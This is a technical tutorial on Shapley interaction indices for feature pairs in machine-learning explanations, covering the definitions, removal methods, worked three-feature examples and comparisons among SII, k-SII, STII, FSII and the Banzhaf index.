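# Shapley interaction indices for pairs of features, and how to estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling

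## What a pairwise interaction is and why single-feature scores hide it

A Shapley interaction index assigns a number to each pair of input features in a predictive model. The number measures how far the joint effect of the two features departs from the sum of their separate effects, averaged over which other features are present. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies groups of players who earn a payoff together and have to divide it. Researchers adopted it to explain machine-learning models because the usual explanation of a prediction lists one score per feature, with no separate entry for an effect that two features produce together.

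*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction from the developers of shapiq, a Python package for computing these indices, uses a model that predicts California house prices from inputs including longitude, latitude and median income. The model predicts $454,000 for a house close to San Francisco and $210,000 for a similar house that is also near the ocean but far from any major hotspot. Neither coordinate explains the gap alone. Shapley values, the most common single-feature scores, show both longitude and latitude raising the San Francisco price. Separating out the pairwise interaction leaves longitude with a large effect of its own and latitude with almost none, because latitude mattered only in combination with longitude.

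Interactions can also be used to test a language model. A sentiment classifier has to combine "not" with the "good" or "bad" it modifies. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that if no interaction appears between the two words, the network needs fixing.

### From a trained model to a game

A trained model is a fixed function that takes a row of n features and returns a number, such as a price or a risk. N denotes the full set of features. To find out what a feature contributes to one prediction, an analyst removes it and looks at how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods work by removing features. Few models accept a missing input, so the analyst has to simulate removal, for instance by substituting a neutral value, averaging the model's output over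 values from the data, or using a second model trained without the feature.

A coalition is a subset S of N whose features are treated as present and the rest as absent. Three features give eight coalitions, counting the empty one and the full one. The value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition. For a single prediction, v(S) is usually the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use the expected output given those values, so v(N) is the prediction itself and v(∅) is the average prediction. The value function can also measure something global, such as the model's accuracy over a whole dataset (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023, *SHAP-IQ*). Either way, every quantity defined below depends on the model only through v(S).

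The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In a nonlinear model this difference changes with S, so a single score for i has to combine many of them. The Shapley value does so by averaging over orders. Let the features join one at a time, in an order drawn at random from all n! possible orders, and record how much v changes when i joins. The average of that change is the Shapley value of i. If S has s members, then s!(n − s − 1)! of the orders put exactly the members of S ahead of i, and this count gives the formula

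φ(i) = Σ w(s) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(s) = s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i.

The argument for using this particular average is a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms together. Efficiency requires the scores of all features to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry requires equal scores for features with interchangeable roles. Linearity requires a feature's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in each. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero. Lloyd Shapley's original 1953 list had three axioms, according to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, because his efficiency axiom also covered features that change nothing.

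Because the efficiency axiom requires the scores to account for the whole prediction, any effect that two features produce jointly must be included in their individual scores. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree for disease risk. The tree outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and with equal numbers of patients in each leaf the average output is 20. Shapley values divide the 60-point rise equally, 30 to fever and 30 to cough. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the same 60 points, the equal split was also the most popular answer. It is a sensible division of credit, but a model in which each symptom raised the expected risk by 30 points, regardless of the other symptom, would receive the same scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two models.

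### The second difference and the Möbius coefficient

What separates those two models is whether the effect of one symptom changes when the other is present. For features i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the second difference measures that change:

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Grouping the terms in pairs shows that this is the marginal contribution of i to S ∪ {j} minus its marginal contribution to S. Swapping i and j leaves it unchanged. A positive value means that the features reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they are partly redundant, as when two columns carry much the same information. In the fever tree, one known symptom raises the expected risk from 20 to 40 and both raise it to 80, so the second difference is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. In the additive alternative, one symptom raises the risk to 50, so the second difference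 is 80 − 50 − 50 + 20 = 0.

The zero is no accident of the numbers. Suppose i and j add up independently, which means that v splits into two parts, v = g + h, where the presence of j never affects g and the presence of i never affects h. Other features may enter both parts in any way. Then

Δ(S) = (g(S ∪ {i}) + h(S ∪ {j})) − (g(S ∪ {i}) + h(S)) − (g(S) + h(S ∪ {j})) + (g(S) + h(S)) = 0

for every S, because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The converse also holds: if the second difference vanishes for every coalition, v splits in this way. A constant added to v cancels too, so the baseline v(∅) has no influence on interactions.

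To see where a nonzero second difference comes from, it helps to break v into pieces. The Möbius coefficient m(T) is the part of v that belongs to exactly the group T and to none of its subgroups. The value of a coalition is then the sum of the coefficients of all groups inside it:

v(S) = Σ m(T), over all T ⊆ S

This equation determines the coefficients uniquely. For a single feature, m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the second difference at the empty coalition. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. Game theorists call these coefficients dividends or Harsanyi dividends. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* how to convert between them, the value function and several interaction indices without losing information. Much of what follows uses one of their identities: the second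 difference of i and j at S is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of every group that contains both i and j and whose other members all lie in S.

### A game with three features

Suppose the only nonzero Möbius coefficients for three features are m1 = 10, m2 = 4, m12 = 6 and m123 = 12, where subscripts list the features in each group. A coalition's value is the sum of the coefficients of all groups it contains. Feature 1 is worth 10 alone and feature 2 is worth 4. Having both adds 6 more, and having all three adds a further 12. Feature 3 contributes only when features 1 and 2 are both present.

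| Coalition | Coefficients inside it | v |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 0 |
| {1} | 10 | 10 |
| {2} | 4 | 4 |
| {3} | none | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 10 + 4 + 6 | 20 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 10 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 + 4 + 6 + 12 | 32 |

With only six orders, the Shapley values are easy to compute by hand. Each row of the next table takes one order and shows what each feature adds when it joins.

| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
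|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 17 | 11 | 4 |

The averages add up to 32, consistent with the efficiency property. The Möbius coefficients give the same numbers faster, because the Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the features in its group. Feature 1 gets 10 + 6/2 + 12/3 = 17, feature 2 gets 4 + 6/2 + 12/3 = 11, and feature 3 gets 12/3 = 4.

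Feature 3 has no effect of its own, though a reader who saw only the scores 17, 11 and 4 would naturally assume it had a small one. It adds 12 to the coalition {1, 2} and 0 to the empty coalition, {1} and {2}. Its score of 4 is a weighted average of these contributions, and it never adds 4 to any coalition. An additive game with coefficients 17, 11 and 4 has the same Shapley values, but there feature 3 adds 4 to every coalition. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the explanation, because removing feature 1 reduces feature 3's contribution to 0 in the first game and leaves it at 4 in the additive game.

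### One number per pair

The second difference reveals the interaction that single-feature scores hide, but its value depends on which other features are present, so it doesn't give the pair a single score. For features 1 and 2 without feature 3, it is 20 − 10 − 4 + 0 = 6. With feature 3 present, it is 32 − 10 − 4 + 0 = 18. Both values are correct. The first is the pair's own coefficient, and the second also includes the triple's coefficient of 12.

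The first number compares only v({1, 2}) with v({1}) + v({2}). Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal explain in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that this comparison is too narrow, because an interaction index should also reflect what happens when i, j or both join coalitions that already have members. In a model with 20 features, the comparison at the empty coalition describes the pair with the other 18 features removed, which may be far from the prediction that needs explaining. A single score per pair therefore requires a weighted average over coalitions.

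The Shapley interaction index, or SII, uses

SII(i, j) = Σ (s!(n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!) · Δ(S)

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j, and s is again the size of S. The weights come from the same random orders as those of the Shapley value. Glue i and j together so that they join as one item. That leaves n − 1 items and (n − 1)! orders, of which s!(n − s − 2)! put exactly the members of S ahead of the glued pair. For features 1 and 2 there are just two orders. The pair joins before feature 3, where the second difference is 6, or after it, where it is 18. Each has weight 1/2, so the SII is 12.

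The value of 12 can also be derived from Shapley values. *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues, 2022) proves that the SII of i and j equals the Shapley value of j in a game where i is always present, minus its Shapley value in a game where i is always absent. With feature 1 always present, feature 2 adds 10 if it joins before feature 3 and 22 if it joins after, an average of 16. With feature 1 always absent, it adds 4 in both cases. The difference is 12, so the presence of feature 1 raises the Shapley value of feature 2 by 12 points. This is probably the easiest interpretation to give someone who already knows Shapley values.

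The SII can also be computed from the Möbius coefficients. Each group of t features that contains both i and j contributes 1/(t − 1) of its coefficient to the pair's index, because the glued pair joins last among the group's members in 1/(t − 1) of the orders. Features 1 and 2 therefore get 6 + 12/2 = 12. The pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 3 have pairwise coefficients of zero, but each gets 12/2 = 6 from the triple. The SII can therefore be well above zero for a pair that interacts only when a third feature is present, and the three indices together count the triple's 12 one and a half times. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel. If m123 were −12 instead of 12, the second differences of features 1 and 2 would be 6 and −6, and their SII would be 0 even though they interact in every coalition.

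The weights give every coalition size the same total, so individual coalitions that are very small or very large get more weight only because there are fewer of them. Grabisch and colleagues describe the index as the expected second difference at a random coalition, chosen by drawing a size from 0 to n − 2 with equal probability and then drawing a coalition of that size with equal probability. With ten features, each of the nine possible sizes gets a total weight of 1/9. The empty coalition is the only one of its size and gets the full 1/9, while the 70 coalitions of size four get 1/630 each. Other weights produce other indices, such as the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights every coalition equally.

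### Where the index came from

Histories of the index usually begin with Toshiaki Murofushi and Soneda, who proposed it for pairs using multi-attribute utility theory, the study of choices that involve several criteria. Fujimoto and colleagues trace the formula to the game theorist Guillermo Owen and describe Murofushi and Soneda's version as a rediscovery about twenty years later. In *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, Owen (1972) extended the value function from whole coalitions to partial membership, in effect letting each feature be present with some probability. In those terms, the SII is the expected second difference when every other feature is included independently with probability t, averaged over t from 0 to 1. In the three-feature game, the expected second difference of features 1 and 2 is 6 + 12t, and its average is again 12.

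Michel Grabisch later generalised the pair index to groups of any size, and Grabisch and Roubens supplied the axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom carry over from the Shapley value, while a recursive axiom replaces efficiency. For pairs, the recursive axiom requires the relation used above, that the index equals one feature's Shapley value with the other always present minus the same value with the other always absent. For years the index was used mainly in multicriteria decision making, where the players are criteria and the index measures whether two of them overlap or reinforce each other.

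Lundberg and colleagues brought the index to the explanation of individual predictions in their 2018 work on tree models. Their software computes "SHAP interaction values", named after SHAP, their method for attributing predictions with Shapley values. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), they describe these as, to their knowledge, the first approach to interactions in single predictions that went beyond listing decision paths. They put the results in a matrix and split each interaction equally between its two cells, so each entry is half the SII. For features 1 and 2, the formula above gives 12, while the matrix would show 6 in each of the two cells. This difference causes confusion in practice, so anyone who compares numbers from two packages should check which convention each follows.

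The definition has not changed. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which approximates value functions with tensor networks, uses the same pairwise formula and weights and credits them to Grabisch and Roubens. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) extends Shapley interactions to models that predict the time until an event, and again expresses them through Möbius coefficients.

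### Why the exact cost grows as 2^n

Three features needed eight values of v, and n features need 2^n. The sum in the SII runs over the 2^(n−2) coalitions that contain neither i nor j, and each second difference uses four values. These values are all different, because every subset of N contains both i and j, only i, only j, or neither, and so appears in exactly one second difference, exactly once. The weights are all positive, so changing any single v(S) changes the index. Computing it exactly therefore requires all 2^n values, unless we know something about how v behaves.

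Evaluating v is the slow step because each evaluation runs the model at least once, and Fumagalli and colleagues identify it as the limiting factor in machine learning. At one millisecond per evaluation, 10 features take about a second, 20 take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days, and 40 take nearly 35 years. Doubling the hardware's speed allows only one more feature in the same time.

Computing the index for more pairs takes almost no extra work, however, because every pair's SII uses the same 2^n values, only with different signs and weights. For 20 features, one table of 1,048,576 values yields all 190 pairwise indices and the Shapley values.

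## Choosing the model output and how features are removed

The SII is a fixed formula applied to a value function, which depends on the chosen model output and on how features are removed. Two analysts who make different choices can get different answers for the same prediction, even if both compute the index exactly. These choices define the quantity to be estimated, so they come before estimation, and more sampling can't correct a poor choice.

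### Probability or log-odds

A classifier usually offers at least two outputs, the probability p and the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression and most boosted-tree classifiers add up contributions in log-odds, then convert the total to a probability through an S-shaped curve. In one example, a model has log-odds −3 + 2x1 + 2x2, removing a feature sets it to 0, and both features are 1 in the row to be explained.

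| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | 0.047 |
| 1 only | −1 | 0.269 |
| 2 only | −1 | 0.269 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.731 |

Suppose a logistic model has an intercept of −3, and each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds when present. The second difference is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−3) = 0 in log-odds and 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24 in probability. The model has no product term, so the 0.24 comes entirely from the logistic curve, which is steeper near a probability of one half than near zero. With an intercept of −2 the probability interaction is zero, and with −1 it is −0.24. Conversely, probabilities of 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.5 with both are additive, but their log-odds have a second difference of −0.50.

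Log-odds suit questions about how such a model combines its inputs, for instance whether it has learned a dependence between two symptoms or only adds up their evidence. Probability suits questions about consequences, such as a lender's expected loss. If that loss is proportional to the probability of default, the probability interaction measures how much two risk factors together add to the loss beyond what they add separately.

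Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the output of a multi-class model as the raw score for one class, while Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the probability of whichever class the model predicts for the row. Oh's choice is easy to interpret for a single row but needs care when comparing rows. In a two-class model, switching to the other class replaces p with 1 − p and reverses the sign of every interaction, so scores have opposite meanings for rows on opposite sides of the cut-off.

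An analyst who averages over background data also has to choose the output scale, such as log-odds or probability, before averaging. Two background rows with log-odds of −3 and 1 have a mean of −1, which converts to a probability of 0.27, but the mean of their probabilities is 0.39.

### Three ways to remove a feature

A fixed baseline replaces every removed feature with a constant, such as zero or the training mean. Write x_S for the row's actual values on the features in S, and b for the baseline values of the rest. Then

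v(S) = f(x_S, b)

and each coalition costs one model call. The result depends heavily on the reference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x1 · x2 at the point (1, 1), where changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the single-feature scores. The interaction changes too. With baseline (0, 0) the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With baseline (1, 0) it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because feature 1 already sits at its baseline value and removing it has no effect. Any feature in that position has zero interaction with every other feature, however the model uses it.

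Marginal removal draws the missing values from background data:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The analyst keeps the row's own values for S, copies the remaining values from each background row in turn, and averages the model outputs. Copying all the remaining values from the same background row preserves relationships among the removed features, but not between removed and kept features. Since this v is an average of baseline games, the marginal interaction is the average of the baseline interactions over the background rows. Many papers call this method "interventional".

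Conditional removal, also known as observational removal, keeps that link:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Removed features can be drawn from their conditional distribution given the kept features, so if the kept features include an age of six, the heights drawn are children's heights. This requires estimating the conditional distribution for every coalition. Researchers have used Gaussian models, copulas, neural networks and nearby training rows, and each approximation gives its own value function.

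*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent. For a linear model, marginal removal also agrees with a baseline at the feature means. Both averaging methods require many model calls per coalition, and using too few background rows can produce spurious interactions.

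### When one feature duplicates another

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) has an example that shows the difference most clearly. Two binary features are always equal, and each value has probability one half. The model uses only the first feature, f = x1. The table gives the values for a row where both features are 1.

| Coalition | Marginal v | Conditional v |
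|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |
| Second difference | 0 | −1/2 |

The methods disagree only about the coalition {2}. Marginal removal draws x1 from the background without regard to x2, so the average output stays at 1/2. Under conditional removal, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the output is 1. Each feature alone then raises the output by 1/2, but both together also raise it by only 1/2, so the interaction is −1/2. This has the same magnitude as the model's whole response to feature 1 and the opposite sign. For a row with both features at 0, the response is −1/2 and the conditional interaction is +1/2.

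Features that are only partly correlated show a milder version of the same effect. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, take f = x1 + x2, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given x1, the expected value of x2 is ρx1, so v({1}) = (1 + ρ)x1. Likewise, v({2}) = (1 + ρ)x2. The second difference is therefore −ρ(x1 + x2). With ρ = 0.5 and both features at 1, this additive model outputs 2 and has a conditional interaction of −1, while its marginal interaction is 0.

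The zero holds for any model with no term that involves both i and j. Such a model is the sum of a part that ignores j and a part that ignores i. Marginal averaging preserves that split, so every second difference of i and j is zero, however the features are correlated. Conditional averaging doesn't preserve it, because knowing j changes the expected values of the features in the part that ignores j.

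In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) study a different decomposition, which can respect the data distribution without this side effect. Each interaction term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. The decomposition of x1 + x2 then has no interaction. Their theory assumes that every combination of values within the features' ranges has some minimum probability density, which rules out features that are exact duplicates of each other.

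### True to the model or true to the data

The original SHAP paper defined removal conditionally and used marginal draws as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is the right definition. A model's inputs cause its output in the sense that the program computes the output from them. To learn what an input does, one sets it to a value and draws the others from their usual distribution, which is marginal removal. This argument needs no assumption about cause and effect outside the model.

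Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add practical objections to conditional removal and prefer a fixed baseline. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model did not use seven of the ten features, yet conditional Shapley values gave those seven nonzero scores. They also showed that all features get equal scores when an analyst conditions on exact matches in the training data and every value in the row being explained is unique. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the row itself, so v(S) equals the prediction for every coalition except the empty one. The second difference is therefore nonzero only at the empty coalition, and with ten features every pair gets an SII of minus one ninth of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over similar rows avoids this, but the results then depend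 on how similar the rows must be.

The main objection to marginal removal is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. In the duplicate example, it uses rows with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which never occur. This does no harm for f = x1, but it matters for a second model, g = x1 · x2. The two models give identical predictions on every row that can occur, so no test on real data could distinguish them. Yet for the row (1, 1), g has a marginal interaction of 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2, while f has none. The conditional interaction is −1/2 for both. A supporter of marginal removal can reply that g really does multiply its inputs and the explanation should show it. A critic can reply that training never determined what either model does at (1, 0), so the difference is an accident of extrapolation. Attackers can also exploit this difference between real and artificial rows. Sarpong and Commey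 describe attacks in which a model discriminates on real data but gives harmless-looking predictions on the artificial rows generated by the explanation method.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In their lending example, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and measured the drop in the predicted log-odds of default. The marginal ranking produced much larger drops than the conditional one. In a second example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across the group.

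Both tests concern single-feature scores. The first is almost guaranteed to favour marginal removal, because for a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its mean. Changing the model also helped in the gene example, where marginal scores reflected the correlations better when Chen and colleagues fitted a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes.

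*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional removal as unsettled and treats the two methods as targeting different quantities. The case for marginal removal seems stronger for interactions than for single features, at least when the question is whether the model combines two inputs. A conditional interaction mixes the model's own combinations with overlap in the data, and its value alone doesn't separate them. It is the better quantity when the overlap itself matters, for example when checking whether other inputs stand in for a sensitive feature that the developers left out. With strongly correlated features, it makes sense to compute both and to check how unrealistic the rows created by marginal removal are.

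### One prediction, a dataset or the loss

So far v has described one row. To summarise a whole dataset, an analyst can average the interaction over all rows, but positive and negative values can cancel. Let x1 and x2 be independent and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let f = x1 · x2. The interaction is 1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half, so the signed average is 0 even though the average magnitude is 1.

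Under conditional removal, the signed SII scores average to zero over the data distribution for every pair of features in every model. The SII is linear, so the average of the scores is the SII of the average value function. Under conditional removal, v(S) is the expected output given the features in S, and its average over the data distribution is the overall mean output for every coalition S. The average value function is therefore constant, so its SII is zero. The same holds for marginal removal when features are independent and the rows come from the background distribution. When features are correlated, the average under marginal removal may not be zero.

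Signed averages remain useful within a subgroup. In Oh's model of medical insurance costs, the interaction component of smoking changes sign at a body-mass index of 30, so separate averages above and below 30 are informative, while an average over everyone would mix effects of opposite sign. Averaging magnitudes keeps such effects but loses their direction, and estimation errors no longer cancel. The result also depends on where the absolute value is taken. Bordt and von Luxburg average the magnitudes of finished scores over rows, whereas Oh takes magnitudes for each background draw within a single prediction, which also keeps effects that would otherwise cancel among the draws.

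A global value function avoids averaging scores. Fumagalli and colleagues define one that measures the variance, over the dataset, of the model's output when only the features in S are known. For independent features, the pair's Möbius coefficient is the variance of its interaction effect, so it can't be negative. In the example above it is 1. With dependent features, the coefficient also includes covariances, which can make it negative. Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative coefficient for latitude and longitude in a boosted-tree model of California house prices and interpreted it as redundancy. The negative sign must come from dependence in the data.

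Another option is to set v(S) to the negative of the model's average loss when only S is known. This explains the model's performance and requires the true labels. Even under marginal removal, it can make interactions depend on correlations between features. In the example f = x1 + x2, with correlation ρ and labels that equal f exactly, v under squared error is −(2 + 2ρ) with no features, −1 with either one and 0 with both, so the second difference is −2ρ. The model is additive and its marginal interaction is zero in every prediction, but the pair still interacts in the loss because the two features overlap in how much error they remove.

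### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use single-feature scores. Most of it carries over. To compute the same pairwise interaction, another analyst needs:

- the exact model, the output and its scale, including the class for a classifier
- what counts as one feature, for instance whether five columns that encode a region are one feature or five
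- the row explained, or the set of rows and the way their scores were combined, including any absolute values
- the removal method, with the baseline values, the background rows themselves, or the conditional sampler and its settings
- the loss and the source of the labels, if v measures performance
- the interaction index and its convention, since some packages split each pair's value between two matrix cells

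The sample entry for a credit model doesn't identify its reference rows, an omission that is easy to make. It gives the output (probability of default), the 14 features, marginal removal and 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and it notes a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. It also reports that the computation was exact, with no sampling error. That is correct for those 1,000 rows, but an analyst who drew a different 1,000 would be computing a slightly different value function.

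## Choosing an interaction index

After fixing v, an analyst must choose how to reduce a pair's second differences to one number. Five indices are in common use: the SII, k-SII, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII), the faithful Shapley interaction index (FSII) and the Banzhaf interaction index. If no group of three or more features has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, all five score a pair by its own Möbius coefficient. They differ only in how they treat larger groups. A triple's coefficient belongs to no single pair, so a list of scores that stops at pairs must either divide it or drop it.

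### Efficiency and why it leaves a choice

When extended to interactions, the efficiency axiom covers all terms up to a chosen maximum order. With maximum order two, the n single-feature terms and the n(n − 1)/2 pair terms must sum to v(N) − v(∅), so adding them to v(∅) recovers the prediction. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes an efficient index as a way to distribute the total over groups of features instead of over individual ones.

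The SII is not efficient in this sense. Its formula gives the Shapley value for a single feature, and the Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅). For the SII to be efficient, the pair terms would therefore have to sum to zero, which they generally don't. In the three-feature game, the Shapley values sum to 32 and the pair terms sum to 24, so the total is 56, but the prediction difference is 32.

Efficiency does not narrow the choice to one index, even combined with the other three Shapley axioms. The four axioms determine a unique index when only single features are scored, but they allow infinitely many once pairs are included. Take three features that produce 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. Symmetry requires one common score a for the three pairs and one common score b for the three single features. Efficiency requires 3a + 3b = 1, so any a is allowed if b = 1/3 − a. Linearity and the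 dummy axiom don't narrow the choice, because neither restricts how a group's effect is divided among its pairs and single features. STII sets a = 1/3 and b = 0, while k-SII and FSII both set a = 1/2 and b = −1/6. Defining any of these indices uniquely therefore requires something beyond the four axioms.

### What defines each index

The SII satisfies the recursive axiom instead of efficiency, so it measures how much one feature's presence changes the other's Shapley value.

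Bordt and von Luxburg introduced k-SII, under the name n-Shapley values, to make the SII add up. They keep the SII for groups of the maximum order k and correct the terms below it. For k = 2, a pair's score is its SII, and the term for feature i is

φ(i) − ½ · Σ SII(i, j), summed over all other features j.

The factor −½ is the first of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that also supplies the corrections at higher orders. The construction builds on the SII and adds no new axiom about how to split an effect. As k increases from 1 to n, the result changes step by step from the Shapley values to the full set of Möbius coefficients.

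STII, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, keeps the terms below the maximum order free of larger effects. With maximum order two, the term for feature i is v({i}) − v(∅), its effect alone. For a pair, let the features join in random order, take the second difference at the set of features that precede both i and j, and average over orders:

STII(i, j) = Σ (2 · s!(n − s − 1)! / n!) · Δ(S)

The additional requirement is the interaction distribution axiom. If a model contains only the joint effect of a group T, every smaller group inside T below the maximum order must score zero. When the maximum order is two, the effect of a triple therefore goes entirely to its pairs. The index is named after the Taylor series, whose last term collects everything the earlier terms leave out.

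*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines FSII by assigning one number to each feature and each pair so that, for every coalition S, the numbers for all features and pairs inside S sum to roughly v(S). The numbers are chosen to minimise the weighted squared error over coalitions. A coalition of size s has weight proportional to 1/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact there and makes the index efficient. With single-feature terms only, the same fit yields the Shapley values. *Faith-Shap* proves that no other index defined by such a fit satisfies all four axioms. Fitting the regression to a sample of coalitions gives an estimate of the index.

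The Banzhaf interaction index averages the second differences with equal weight, 1/2^(n−2) each. It also satisfies the recursive axiom, but it builds on the Banzhaf value, the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions, instead of the Shapley value. Its distinguishing property is that merging two features produces a feature whose Banzhaf value is the sum of theirs. In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of 16 and 10. Merged, they add 20 without feature 3 and 32 with it, an average of 26. The Shapley value lacks this property, since the two features' Shapley values of 17 and 11 sum to 28, but the merged feature's Shapley value is 26. The merging property is useful when the definition of a feature is somewhat arbitrary, as when words are split into pieces.

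### The three-feature game under each index

The Möbius coefficients were m1 = 10, m2 = 4, m12 = 6 and m123 = 12. With maximum order two, the indices give:

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 17 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 56 |
| k-SII | 8 | 2 | −2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 32 |
| STII | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| FSII | 8 | 2 | −2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 32 |
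| Banzhaf | 16 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 53 |

The agreement between k-SII and FSII holds in every three-feature game, but it ends with the fourth feature.

Feature 3 gets −2, even though it has no effect alone and never lowers the value of a coalition, because the pair terms overcount the triple's 12. Each of the three pairs receives half of the 12, for a total of 18, which is 6 too many. Efficiency then requires the single-feature terms to offset the extra 6, so each is reduced by 2. The reduction is easy to miss for features 1 and 2, because their values of 8 and 2 look like ordinary positive effects.

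The −2 makes more sense as a coefficient in a fit. The next table compares the sum of the terms inside each coalition with v.

| Coalition | v | k-SII or FSII | STII |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| {2} | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| {3} | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 32 | 32 | 32 |

No set of single and pair terms can reproduce this game exactly, because the triple has an effect of its own. FSII is off by 2 on each of the six coalitions of one or two features, while STII is exact for single features and off by 4 on every pair. The squared errors sum to 24 for FSII and 48 for STII, so FSII is the better choice here for predicting what the model does with some features missing. But if the entry for feature 3 will be read as "the effect of feature 3", STII gives the right answer and the other two indices are misleading.

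### How much of a larger effect each pair receives

The differences grow with the size of the group. Suppose t features produce an effect of 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair in the group then receives the following share.

| Group size t | SII and k-SII: 1/(t − 1) | STII: 2/(t(t − 1)) | FSII: 6/(t(t + 1)) | Banzhaf: 2^(2−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
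| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/10 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.004 |

These shares follow from published formulas for groups of any size. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) gives 1/(t − s + 1) for the SII of a group of s features and (1/2)^(t−s) for Banzhaf. Setting s = 2 gives the SII and Banzhaf columns above. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists the same two weights. For STII, Dhamdhere and colleagues divide the effect equally among all groups of the maximum order, and t features contain t(t − 1)/2 pairs. For pairs, the general FSII formula of Tsai and colleagues becomes ½ · C(t − 1, 2) / C(t + 1, 4), which simplifies to 6/(t(t + 1)).

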